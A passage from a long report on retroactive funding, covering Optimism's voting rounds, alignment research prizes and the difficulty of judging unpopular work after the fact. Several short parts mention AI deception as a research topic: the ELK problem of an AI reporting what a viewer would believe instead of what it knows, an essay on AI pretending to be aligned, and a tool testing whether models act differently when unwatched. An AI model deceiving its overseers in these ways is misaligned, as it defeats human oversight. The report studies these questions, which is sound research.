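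With 374 projects, a score above 9,000 is equivalent to about four of them splitting the entire budget. The gap between 9,000 and 0.25 is less informative than it looks, because part of it comes from the attacks themselves. The simulated supporters cut their votes for every other project to almost nothing under the mean and median, but leave those votes unchanged under quadratic voting. The study also tested a plain median, without Optimism's Round 3 quorum or Round 4 payment limits.

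Briman and colleagues used artificial ballots and a simplified set of real ones from Round 4, in which 108 badgeholders divided 8 million OP among 229 projects. They measured the cost of bribing voters to raise one project's funding, how many voters an attacker would have to add or remove, and how much random changes in votes altered the result. They also had one voter put 90–99% of their tokens on a single project and measured how much its funding changed.

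They recommend a method called Majoritarian Phantom, which adds imaginary votes to the real ones and then takes each project's median. The imaginary votes start at zero and rise one at a time until the medians add up to the budget. In theory, no voter can get a better result by misreporting what they want. The method resisted manipulation best in the simulations, but its other advantages over Optimism's medians were often small and statistically insignificant. Its results were the third closest to the correct allocation, after those of quadratic voting and the mean.

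Each artificial ballot was half shared opinion and half individual opinion, and the researchers treated the shared opinion as the correct allocation. No project in the simulation could be worth much more than voters generally believed, so the test can't show which rule is best at finding good work that most judges underrate. The test of a single voter's influence has a similar limitation. A specialist who is certain that everyone else has missed something would vote exactly like the simulated manipulator, so a rule that limits the harm a manipulator can do also limits how much the specialist can help.

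In a simpler example from the paper, which is more relevant to contrarian work, two voters want all the money to go to project A and a third wants it all to go to project B. The mean of their votes gives B a third of the money, while the median and Majoritarian Phantom give it nothing. A related method, Independent Markets, raises the imaginary votes at the same time but at different speeds. It gives B a third of the money, and voters still gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, but its results are further overall from what voters asked for. A funder that wants minority opinions to count has good reason to prefer Independent Markets.

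### Did well-known work win?

Buterin found that the winners of the first round were better known than those in a comparable round run by Gitcoin, where the public chooses projects partly for their promise. He considered this an intended result of paying for value already provided. He also thought the winners were of somewhat higher quality, though he called this opinion highly subjective. Every major winner was a technology project, although nothing in the instructions favoured technology. He suspected that this was due to the choice of badgeholders and their unconscious biases.

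Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) reports that all 195 eligible projects in Round 2 received money, even the obscure ones. The 69 voters controlled an average of about 145,000 OP each, so even a small allocation from one voter could be a substantial payment. A project therefore needed only one supportive voter, much as a project selling impact certificates needs only one willing investor.

In the same round, Optimism nominated a list of people who had worked on an Ethereum upgrade called EIP-4844, with a weight for each person's share of the reward. One of Ethereum's core developers argued that payments this specific would encourage work that is more visible and popular. Another wondered whether to choose future tasks according to what interested Optimism. The list also left out some people who should have been on it, even though the company that develops Optimism's software had been deeply involved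 in the upgrade.

In Round 3, Optimism required a project to get at least 17 votes to be paid, which made it harder for projects with few supporters to receive money. Applicants who feared falling short messaged badgeholders en masse, and a small, unrepresentative poll suggested that each badgeholder received more than 15 direct messages. Some badgeholders voted for projects they already knew and liked and left the others blank. The median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the round, enough for about 90 seconds on each of the 643 applications.

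Open Source Observer, which supplied data for the rounds, concluded that such large rounds turn into popularity contests. Its *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* reports that voters struggled to distinguish weak projects from good but little-known ones.

But popularity seems to have affected whether a project was paid more than how much it got. A recipient in the top 1% received only about six times as much as the median recipient. Protocol Guild received the most, 660,000 OP, but that was roughly 6,000 OP for each of its more than 100 contributors, while the 112 individual applicants averaged about 15,000 OP each.

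The fifth of projects that brought Optimism the most in fees, a measure of how heavily they were used, received only 5% of the money. Most of the biggest winners were infrastructure projects that serve Ethereum as a whole. Ordinary users rarely notice these projects, but the voters knew them well.

The 5% figure doesn't prove that the voters were wrong. Fees measure activity, but badgeholders were supposed to consider income too, and a busy application may already earn plenty from its users. Some badgeholders also believed that only free and open software deserved support. But Open Source Observer reports that most badgeholders thought applications deserved more than they received, so the combined result doesn't seem to have reflected what they wanted.

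After Round 1, there was already disagreement about how much judges should take other income into account. *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* gives the example of ten developers considering unpaid work on public software. Five will win a retroactive reward, and each of the ten has a 30% chance of succeeding some other way. If judges ignore other income, each developer has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing. If judges concentrate the rewards on those who found no other success, the chance falls to 20%. Buterin favoured a slight preference for people without other income, but warned that checking who needs money takes effort and encourages projects to hide their wealth. Contrarian researchers would probably benefit from this preference, since they are less likely to have other funding.

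In Round 5, Optimism reduced voters' workload by grouping them by expertise and giving each only 20–30 projects. Experts and non-experts chose noticeably different projects and amounts. Carl Cervone of Open Source Observer recalled that about 80% of survey respondents preferred the experts' allocation after seeing both. This is encouraging for specialised work, although the survey measured voters' satisfaction rather than the quality of the choices.

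Payments in Round 5 were again very even, which gave applicants a reason to split their work into several applications. Cervone, working from memory, said many voters liked to give every useful project 1–2% of the money and were reluctant to give any project more than 10%. A large project might therefore receive 3–5% as a single application but 5–10% in total as five smaller ones.

Other funders have found that money tends to return to the same recipients. Owocki reports that 92% of the money in the second retroactive round at Filecoin, a data storage network, went to returning applicants. He thinks the structure of such rounds tends to make judges ask whether they recognise a project instead of whether it worked. That is plausible, but Geth is as useful this year as it was last year, so a fair judge would also keep paying for it. Asking judges to assess the same work with the names removed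 would help to separate the effect of recognition from that of merit.

### Does counting users remove the bias?

For Round 4, Optimism limited the competition to applications and asked badgeholders which measures of use should count. This made voting much easier. The payments were far less even, and badgeholders generally thought the top projects were fairly rewarded.

One participant in the discussion of *Season 7*, the plan for the 2025 rounds, doubted that Round 4's ranking was any better. This person thought people had liked Round 4 because it paid the top projects so much more than the rest, and questioned whether Layer3 deserved 500,000 OP. The objection is reasonable, because Optimism could have applied the same steep payment scale to a ranking by experts.

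Open Source Observer found that the measures also failed to capture quality and momentum and suited some of the newest applications poorly, including those built on ERC-4337, a standard for more flexible wallets. The narrower rounds planned for 2024 left out education, events and consumer tools, according to Optimism's *Upcoming Retro rounds and their design*. Optimism said this didn't mean that such work was unimportant, but ethereum.cn would have struggled to qualify.

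In Season 7, badgeholders chose between formulas that turned usage data into payments, instead of voting on projects or individual measures as they had before. Open Source Observer wrote the formulas. *Retro Funding S7*, posted by Cervone as cerv1.eth, offered three for applications, all using the money held in an application, its transactions, the fees paid on them and its monthly users. Superscale emphasised current use, while Acceleratooor emphasised growth since the previous period. Goldilocks gave more weight to retention, measured as the lower of the current and previous figures. Voters could approve more than one formula, and Goldilocks won with 53 approvals, compared with 36 for Superscale and 16 for Acceleratooor.

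When Cervone tested the formulas on past applicants, two large financial applications, Aave and Aerodrome, ranked in the top three under every one. Even the growth formula favoured size, because it measured growth as an absolute increase. An application whose holdings rise from $1 billion to $1.05 billion therefore scores higher than one that grows from $1 million to $10 million. The three formulas that badgeholders could choose from reflected different views of impact, but were all calculated from the same four counts.

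The formulas did bring in new recipients. Cervone reports in *Analyzing the impact of Retro Funding Season 7* that 200 of 325 applicants received money and that only a third of the recipients had been in Round 4. ERC-4337 was now among the top projects, so a gap in the data can be closed once people know about it. But the other leading recipients included Uniswap, Aave and Aerodrome, which were already well known. Most of the money could also have gone to a few established projects despite the high turnover of recipients.

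A good reputation among Ethereum developers helped a project in the earlier votes. Once formulas based on usage data were introduced, a project needed activity that a computer could count on the blockchain, whether or not any badgeholder had heard of it. This helps an obscure application with many users, but not an obscure idea that nobody uses yet.

### Did anyone build something different?

Many Round 2 recipients were surprised to be paid. Optimism concluded that the cycle it had hoped for, in which builders and investors put in money and effort because they expect payment, had not yet formed.

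By Round 3, people were certainly responding to the money, most clearly in how they applied. Badgeholders excluded 967 applications, up from two in the previous round, and applicants spent time lobbying for votes. A commenter on Open Source Observer's review later said that projects were starting to treat the measures as a guide to what Optimism would fund. This may be the start of the intended effect, but it is one person's observation.

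In *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?*, Cervone compared developer activity before and after Round 3 and found that it had risen, even relative to blockchain projects that had never received retroactive funding. However, badgeholders had picked projects that were already doing well and might have grown faster anyway. The projects could also have used the payments to hire developers, as they would with a grant. And if the hope of future rewards motivates people, it should also have motivated some of the unfunded projects in the comparison group.

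Open Source Observer acknowledged in its review of Rounds 2–5 that it had no data showing that retroactive funding produced better outcomes. Overlapping programmes make such data harder to interpret, and the Optimism Grants Council's *Grants Council Season 7 Retrospective Report* warns that crediting one incentive with the combined effect of several can be misleading.

A better test would compare each funded project with a weighted combination of unfunded projects that had followed the same path before the funding. Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*, uses a method of this kind to study Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund and describes the causal effect of public funding on open source projects as unresolved. Even this test would mostly measure what projects do with money after they receive it. To measure the effect of expecting a reward, researchers would need to compare builders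 who knew a reward was promised with similar builders who didn't.

### What became of the programme?

By late 2026, the rounds had stopped. In mid-2025, the Optimism Budget Board recommended at most 5 million OP in its *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, 69% less than for Season 7, citing difficult economic conditions and the work still needed to show that the programme was effective in the long run. That July, voters let through the Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025), a plan to pay applications up to 1.35 million OP, but the Foundation later reported that no new round began after Season 7.

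Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced in January that retroactive funding would stop for at least 12 months while the organisation concentrated on its core software and business customers. Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) added that letting the community allocate money no longer suited its strategy. In June, Optimism Foundation's *Governance Update #12* indefinitely paused the Citizens' House, whose members had voted in the rounds.

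As of August 2026, Optimism had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of what it had reserved for retroactive funding. It forecast that no more would enter circulation before May 2027, and it may move the remaining tokens to other uses.

Optimism's change of business strategy is weak evidence against retroactive funding, but it confirms Ben Kuhn's 2015 worry that the incentive lasts only as long as people believe the buyer will return. Anyone who started work in 2025 hoping for a reward in 2026 had no buyer, even though more than 90% of the reserve was unspent. Optimism had set aside the tokens but had not committed to spending them on a fixed schedule.

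### Which lessons apply to research?

Combining votes is likely to be at least as hard in research. Only a few judges will understand an unusual result in alignment theory, so a funder has to decide whether the lack of votes from the others should count against it. Having specialists review the work helps, but Optimism found that badgeholders with expertise in a field usually also worked on projects in it. In a small research community, excluding everyone with a personal connection could leave nobody able to judge.

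Open Source Observer also concluded that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging how much more. A research funder could therefore ask its judges only to rank projects and decide separately how steeply payments should rise for higher ranks. The funder would still need to stop researchers from spreading one result across several papers, for the same reason that software teams had to divide their work in Round 5.

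Software use can be counted within months, while a theoretical result about AI may have no practical use for years. Optimism also earned fees from the activity it counted, so its data were directly related to something it wanted. Research has no equally good measure. Citations and downloads mostly reflect attention from other researchers, and a contrarian result starts with less of it, even if the result is sound.

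Open Source Observer recommended more frequent rounds so that Optimism could learn faster. Frequent rounds make sense for software, but in research they would favour work that produces something to assess before the next vote.

Badgeholders found it hard to reward software projects only for their past impact. After Round 2, they debated whether to consider a project's expected future value too, and most respondents to an informal Twitter poll thought it should count. Judges of research would have to estimate future value more often, because much of the value of a new result depends on what others later do with it.

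Pocket Network, an infrastructure project, used some of its retroactive money from Optimism in a $475,000 retroactive round of its own for specialised contributors. Owocki argues that such rounds can reach people the larger programme would never have noticed. A research funder could similarly let individual specialists spend part of its retroactive budget as they see fit. One informed judge could then pay for a result that the median voter would value at nothing, but the funder would have to trust that judge much more than it trusts any single member of a panel.

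## What have prizes for finished work bought in AI alignment?

Three contests between 2017 and 2023 paid about $560,000 for writing on AI alignment and the risks from AI. They got people to finish half-written ideas and brought in some newcomers. There is little sign that they financed research lasting more than a few weeks, and the longest-running contest mostly rewarded people already working on alignment.

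Christiano, who had bought parties and blog posts through his impact purchase in 2015, also paid for the AI Alignment Prize. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about keeping the goals of smarter-than-human AI in line with humanity's. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length, but authors had to first publish them within a two-month window. Christiano made the final decision without fixed criteria.

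The prize, which ran for four rounds, was close to retroactive funding because nobody had to describe the result in advance. Even a paper arguing that alignment was less of a problem than people thought could qualify.

| Round | Entries | Total paid | Main winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | $15,000 to 6 entries | Scott Garrabrant ($5,000) |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | $15,000 to 5 entries | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter ($5,000) |
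| Until June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 to 2 entries | Vanessa Kosoy; Alexander Turner |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 to 4 entries | Turner ($7,500); Abram Demski and Garrabrant ($7,500) |

Many of the winners published on LessWrong, a discussion site. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

Garrabrant's first winning post classified the ways a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries to maximise it. Turner worked on preventing an AI from causing unwanted side effects, and Demski and Garrabrant worked on how an agent can reason about a world it is part of.

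Four of the first six winners worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Foundational Research Institute, which already did this kind of research. Five of the eleven later awards went to people who had won before.

John Maxwell, who had no affiliation, is the clearest case of a winner whose position the judges rejected. In *AI Alignment Prize Winners and Next Round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) said they weren't fans of his overall proposal but found the philosophy behind it intriguing, and they gave him $2,000. A grant panel that disliked his plan would have had trouble funding him, because it would have had only the plan to judge.

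### Would the winners have done the work anyway?

Garrabrant's post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written. He thought he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it got him writing in public and led to his later posts. Kosoy's essay, a research agenda for a mathematical theory of learning agents, won the third round, and Kosoy thought the prize had at least made it appear sooner. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but felt that a more speculative essay would suit this contest. In both cases the prize paid someone with a research job to write up ideas they already had.

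Turner was a newcomer, a student researching molecule design. He spent 5–10 hours a week for a few months on his first idea, an AI allowed to cause only the kinds of change on an approved list. He also used the idea for an internship application and a statistics project. His follow-up took about 13 hours. The prize rewarded this work, but he had other reasons to do it.

Some people responded to the prize for reasons other than the money. One LessWrong reader was putting real effort into alignment for the first time because they took the contest as a sign that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs. Another person considered writing more to pursue the prize but ended up doing no extra work.

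The second round of the AI Alignment Prize started an argument about what the prize money bought. In *AI Alignment Prize Round 2 Winners* (2018), Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave first prize to Everitt and Hutter for a detailed paper on possible sources of misalignment. A reader objected that the paper was 67 pages long and must have been under way before the round, so the prize couldn't have produced any new work. Christiano answered that he wanted a world where people doing good alignment work had plenty of money, and that withholding the prize would only have left the money with him. He also worried that if prizes went only to work they had caused, every winner would have to make the prize look decisive.

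In his answer, Christiano treats the prize partly as a gift to good researchers, but a funder who wants to finance rejected ideas has to care whether the payment changes anything.

### Why the organisers stopped

Slepnev suggested ending the AI Alignment Prize, and the others agreed. In the discussion of *AI Alignment Prize Round 4 Winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019), he said that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He said prestige was a stronger motive, but each fall in entries reduced the prestige and so led to another. He guessed that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. The main burden was the time the prize took, and he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

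The average payout per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, while the number of entries fell by three-quarters. This doesn't prove that money made no difference, because entrants couldn't know how few rivals they would have. One entrant thought about 30 people had tried and given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. Another reader had stopped paying attention once the prize seemed to go to established people for work they would have done anyway.

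Other readers thought Slepnev had given up too early. One argued that if a few researchers produce most of the value in a field, they will win the first prizes. Promising outsiders would spend months learning the subject only after seeing that the prizes continued, which could take more than a year. This reader wanted funders to commit to prizes well in advance, so that people would trust that prizes would still be available for an idea that needed six months of thought. Another reader had missed the fourth deadline and was preparing an entry for a fifth round, which was never held.

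One commenter proposed replacing the contest with two prizes. The first would be a conventional honour for the best work. The second would pay for every entry that was good enough, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for it. Buterin favoured giving a slight preference to people without other income in Optimism's rounds. Deducting earlier funding goes further and has the same drawback.

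Slepnev instead concluded that rewarding the best work was a poor way to bring people into the field. He wrote that beginners need small, gradual rewards and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might do more.

### Which ideas lasted?

Some of the winning ideas attracted further work or funding. Within months, David Manheim and Garrabrant had turned part of the taxonomy into a paper. Five years later, ALTER, a research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's agenda, which is evidence of lasting support from one organisation but not of wide adoption.

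It's harder to say which of these ideas were unpopular at the time. Research on agents smarter than humans was unusual in computer science, but the judges and most of the winners belonged to a small community that took it seriously.

When Garrabrant entered the second round, he couldn't decide which of four posts to submit. He ranked them by how important he thought their insights were, and the order was exactly the reverse of their karma, the score a post gets from readers' votes. A contest decided by those votes would probably have favoured the two he valued least. He suggested that important ideas might be harder to follow, or that the pattern was noise. The judges let him enter all four, and he won $4,000 for his posts from that round.

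### Waiting a year before judging

Each winter, LessWrong's users reassess posts from the previous calendar year, one to two years after publication, when the initial excitement has passed. According to LessWrong, a post needs two preliminary votes to reach a month of discussion, and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. The final ballot uses quadratic voting, as Optimism's first round did.

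In the early years of LessWrong's review, roughly the top ten posts won prizes. The site's index lists prize announcements for posts written between 2018 and 2021, but for posts from 2022 it lists new artwork for the winners instead. Slepnev had thought prestige mattered more than money, and the review has moved toward prestige. LessWrong has also paid people to write reviews, offering $50 to $200 in one round. This is a cheap way to get careful reassessments of past work, which are scarce in any retroactive scheme.

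According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026), users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. They nominated 671, of which 196 received a review and a positive score, and the top 50 won a place in the site's permanent collection. Joe Carlsmith took first place and wrote six of the 50.

86% of posts dropped out at the nomination stage, where a post's main problem is that nobody remembers it. One specialist can do a lot to rescue a neglected post at this stage, with one other person to second the nomination. The organiser praised Kosoy, now a prolific reviewer, for picking posts on subjects that other reviewers tended to overlook. He also said that few reviews changed his vote, but that the reviewer voters disagreed with most had changed it at least once.

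Minority opinions fare worse in the final vote. There were 363 voters, and the site gave more weight to those with more karma. Earlier results suggest that this weighting may not matter much, since opening the vote to users with less karma had barely changed the top ten or the top fifty. Technical posts are at a further disadvantage because some voters don't feel able to judge them. The published ranking doesn't compare posts with the karma they had when they were new, so readers can't tell from it how often an alignment post that was first ignored does well a year later.

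LessWrong has also experimented with letting people bet on which posts will score highly in the review. Like the price of an impact certificate, these bets are predictions of how finished work will later be judged, but none of the money goes to the author.

### Paying people to disagree

A funder can also pay for disagreement directly. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about AI. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) gave entrants a choice of two questions. The first was how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, meaning AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost. The second was how likely it was that losing control of AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070.

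A panel of employees judged the essays. Two-thirds of the score depended on whether an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts involved. The judges published their initial estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from 5% to 50% on the second. They stayed anonymous so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to one judge's opinions.

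The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners.

| Prize | Author | Argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates suggest that markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become both capable and misaligned |
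| $37,500 | David Wheaton | By default, an AI has less than a 1% chance of pretending to be aligned |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparisons with past events give a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Taking uncertainty into account properly lowers the estimated risk |

Schukraft said the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder, as one would expect of a contest for the best challenges to the funder's views. So a funder can pay for conclusions it rejects, provided it says in advance that it wants them. But these conclusions were unpopular mainly with the funder, and many economists and computer scientists would have found them ordinary.

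He also said the essays hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges sometimes rewarded an essay for clearly stating an argument they didn't accept, which the rules allowed.

Before the deadline, the philosopher David Thorstad had asked for judges from outside Open Philanthropy, because he thought its staff held strong and unusual views about AI. Schukraft replied that outsiders would find it harder to say what would change the funder's mind. He admitted that his colleagues might miss an excellent point from someone with a radically different worldview, because they wouldn't know the conventions that person wrote in. Both had a point, and any retroactive funder faces the same choice between inside and outside judges.

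Readers disagreed about whether the winning essays were good. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates and still stood by his rebuttal. He hadn't thought to enter it, and he doubted that anyone else had entered a rebuttal either. This is a weakness of paying for challenges to a worldview, because someone who defends the worldview against a bad challenge is less likely to be paid.

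Zach Stein-Perlman, who later criticised the 2024 certificate market, thought the essays he had looked at were either weak evidence or doomed by their methods. One of them, by Bates, used a geometric mean to combine forecasters' estimates. Stein-Perlman said its headline figure should have been the ordinary average, a 9.7% chance of catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, defended the geometric mean but thought Bates had gone wrong earlier, by treating the steps towards catastrophe as independent. Even with the finished essay to read, people who knew the subject well disagreed about what was wrong with it.

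Open Philanthropy made one further payment that came closer to pure retroactive funding. It gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which people forecast existential risks and tried to persuade each other. The institute hadn't entered the contest, and Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, so the award added only about 1% to that amount.

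### A problem fixed in advance

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, ran the opposite kind of prize in early 2022, for work on a problem it had chosen and called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For example, an AI might be guarding a diamond when a thief hacks the security camera so that the picture looks normal. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train it to report what it knows instead of what a person watching the video would believe.

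The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the situations in which known training methods would fail. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it worked in all of them, even if the centre could then think of a new one where it would fail. An especially promising or original idea could earn $50,000. The centre also paid four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made, including $2,000 to Maxwell.

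Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records a $20,000 payment to Sam Marks for a proposal that the centre believed it could refute. Marks suggested penalising an AI if its answers change suddenly when almost nothing in the room has changed. For example, a thief might put a false picture in front of a camera watching a diamond, a little faster on each attempt. Once the picture goes up between two frames, a viewer notices nothing, so an AI that reports what a viewer would believe switches from saying that the diamond has gone to saying that it is safe. The centre replied that an AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. In that case, an honest AI's answers would also change suddenly.

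A researcher could predict this verdict much better than that of a panel looking for interesting work, because anyone could check a proposal against the list before submitting it, and the centre commented on rough outlines by email. But the contest offered little to someone who thought the whole problem was the wrong one to study. Their closest route to a prize was to argue that some of the listed difficulties couldn't occur together.

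The contest attracted 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the centre, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The centre admitted that its standards had shifted between the first and second halves of the contest, so entrants faced some risk of an arbitrary decision even though the problem was fixed.

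The centre wanted a solution, but it also wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to contribute. For the second aim, it didn't matter if they rediscovered old ideas. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, had almost no formal technical education. After 20–30 hours of work he produced proposals that would have earned $15,000 if he hadn't been on the centre's board. He had discussed AI safety with Christiano for years, so he wasn't an ordinary beginner, and he didn't think his proposals were much of an advance. But he finished with a good understanding of why the problem was hard.

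### Could anyone live on prizes?

Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $500–$750 an hour. Few people could expect that rate, since only 16% of proposals won a full prize. Those prizes averaged about $7,800, and many researchers would need more than that for two months of full-time work, even if they were certain to win.

The AI Alignment Prize paid less. Garrabrant won in three of its four rounds and received at most $16,500 over more than a year. One LessWrong employee didn't enter because he thought a winning entry would take him about a month, and he had a job. He also noticed that nearly all the winners either worked on alignment full time or had the financial support to do so. Turner was the main exception, and he won with short pieces of work he did in his spare time.

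Mara's six months of research cost $50,000. In these contests, only Open Philanthropy's two first prizes were that large, and she would have been competing with 134 other entries. She would also have had to trust the sponsor to pay. Open Philanthropy's contest replaced one with larger prizes at the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy (2022) accepted work from September 2022 onwards partly because many people had already put significant time into their entries, but it had no obligation to do so.

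There is little public record of comparable prizes for finished alignment research in 2025 or 2026. ALTER's earlier prize for work on Kosoy's agenda came closer than the others to suiting someone with a long project and an unusual approach. The judges already believed in the agenda, so entrants didn't have to persuade sceptics in the field of its value. The winner might also get a research job at ALTER to continue the work, with a salary that no longer depended on winning prizes.

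## Can judges recognise unpopular research that turned out to be valuable?

Judges can usually tell whether a finished project did what it set out to do. They are much less reliable at estimating how much it mattered, and the value of unusual research often takes years to become clear. A scheme that evaluates work after six or twelve months will probably miss much of the good unpopular research it was meant to reward.

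The case for retroactive funding assumes that results are easier to judge than plans. In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues accept that hindsight reduces uncertainty, but after four of Optimism's funding rounds they still consider it "fundamentally difficult" to measure how much a project achieved and what caused the results.

### Four separate judgments

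To price a finished project, a judge has to determine whether it succeeded, estimate how much it mattered, divide the credit, and estimate what would have happened without it. Some of these tasks are much easier than others, and which ones are easy depends on the project.

Suppose Lena builds a tool that tests whether a language model behaves differently when its input suggests nobody is watching, and forty research teams use it. Suppose also that Tomas proves that, under certain assumptions, a popular training method can't distinguish a model that reports the information it has from one that reports what its graders want to hear. If those assumptions hold for real systems, the people working on the method should probably work on something else.

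**Did it succeed?** Lena can point to her users, though there may be little public evidence of who uses even a popular tool. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes forecasts of what donations to 18 AI safety proposals would achieve in 2026. For Transluce, which makes tools for studying AI models, success meant that a leading AI company or a government safety institute documented its use of the tools in an official evaluation. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* says that many such organisations already use the tools privately but rarely name the toolmaker in public. The forecasts also left out proposals that didn't fit the chosen kind of outcome, such as a project to raise public awareness.

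A mathematician or a proof-checking program can confirm Tomas's proof, perhaps with more certainty than anyone can have about Lena's users. But a correct proof doesn't show that his assumptions describe real AI systems, and the theorem rules out the method only if they do.

If Lena's tool saves each team two weeks of work at $4,000 a week, it is worth $320,000. The true saving might be as little as one week or as much as four, so the tool could be worth anywhere from $160,000 to $640,000. A funder could work with a range that wide.

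Suppose fifty researchers use the popular method at a cost of $200,000 each per year, and Tomas's theorem leads half of them to abandon it a year earlier than they otherwise would have. That redirects $5 million of research. If their new work is 20% more useful, the theorem is worth $1 million. If his assumptions were wrong and the old method was 20% more useful, the theorem did $1 million of damage. In both cases, the judge sees twenty-five researchers change subject.

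**Who deserves the credit?** Software records show who wrote each part of Lena's tool, but not how much credit should go to the people who wrote the free software it is built on. Tomas may have proved an objection that somebody else raised informally years earlier, and a third person may have written the explanation that persuaded people. Persuading people can be a large part of the work when a result is unpopular.

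David Rhys-Bernard was unusually clear with the judges about how much of his forecasting study investors had funded in Manifund's first round. He explained in Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* that another funder had already paid for most of the research. He told the judges which sections of his paper to count, and reported that he had spent only $1,100 of the investors' $3,000. A less candid seller could have presented the whole paper as the result of the investors' money.

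**What would have happened otherwise?** If a rival would have released a similar tool nine months later, Lena deserves payment for roughly nine months of use. Tomas may have a stronger claim, because few people try to prove unpopular theorems and somebody else might have taken years to do it. But the method could have lost support for other reasons, such as disappointing experiments.

It helps to ask researchers, before the work starts, how likely they are to succeed with and without funding. Rhys-Bernard put his chance of recruiting 30 expert forecasters at 75% with the money and 10% without it. He missed the target and later called himself overconfident, but his estimates were better evidence for the judges than a later recollection from someone hoping to be paid.

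### What makes alignment results harder to judge

Much alignment research is meant to make AI systems safe when they are far more capable than today's. A judge may have to decide whether that research was valuable before such systems exist. Lena's tool might work well on current models but fail on one that can recognise the test, and her forty users can't tell whether it will. If very capable systems arrive and nothing goes wrong, it will still be hard to tell whether there was a disaster to prevent and, if so, which research prevented it.

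Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes a related problem in funding work on laws and institutions for AI. The foundation was unsure whether it could reach many intermediate goals, or whether reaching them would be good or bad for society. Paying after a goal has been reached removes only the doubt about whether it can be reached. Likewise, if the aim of Tomas's theorem was to get people to abandon the method, a judge could see that they had abandoned it and still not know whether that was good for society.

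Funders may be partly to blame for this difficulty. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* argues that donors make work hard to assess by failing to ask the right questions at the right time. They often monitor bednets closely, even though there is little uncertainty about them, and don't monitor policy and advocacy at all. This is a fair criticism. A funder could agree with Tomas in advance on an experiment to test his assumptions in current models, and pay part of the reward if they hold. The remaining doubt would be whether they also hold in future models, which experiments on current ones can't fully settle.

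Negative results can also look like failures. If Tomas had spent a year trying to make the popular method work and given up, he might have learned nearly as much, but a judge couldn't easily tell whether the method didn't work or he had used it badly. A proof avoids this ambiguity, but it still produces nothing anyone can use, and the people best qualified to assess it may have spent years on the method it rules out.

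*Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* describes a social science experiment which suggests that experts may be hard to persuade. Researchers asked doctoral students, academics and policy practitioners to predict a trial's results, and told some of them that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasters stayed too optimistic, and self-described experts in the area were particularly resistant to the pilot's result. Pilots are usually small, so people may sometimes be right to discount them, and a proof might have been more persuasive. But an expert can always question whether a proof's assumptions apply.

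The pool of potential judges is also small. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of them will have funded the method that Tomas's theorem rules out. They might still judge the theorem fairly, but to pay him they would have to accept that some of their own grants had been mistakes.

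### How long does novel work wait for recognition?

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured the delay in recognising novel research using 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. They scored each article by counting the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier article had cited together, giving a pair more weight if the two journals had little in common. Only 11% of the articles contained any new pairs. They called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it had a new pair but a lower score.

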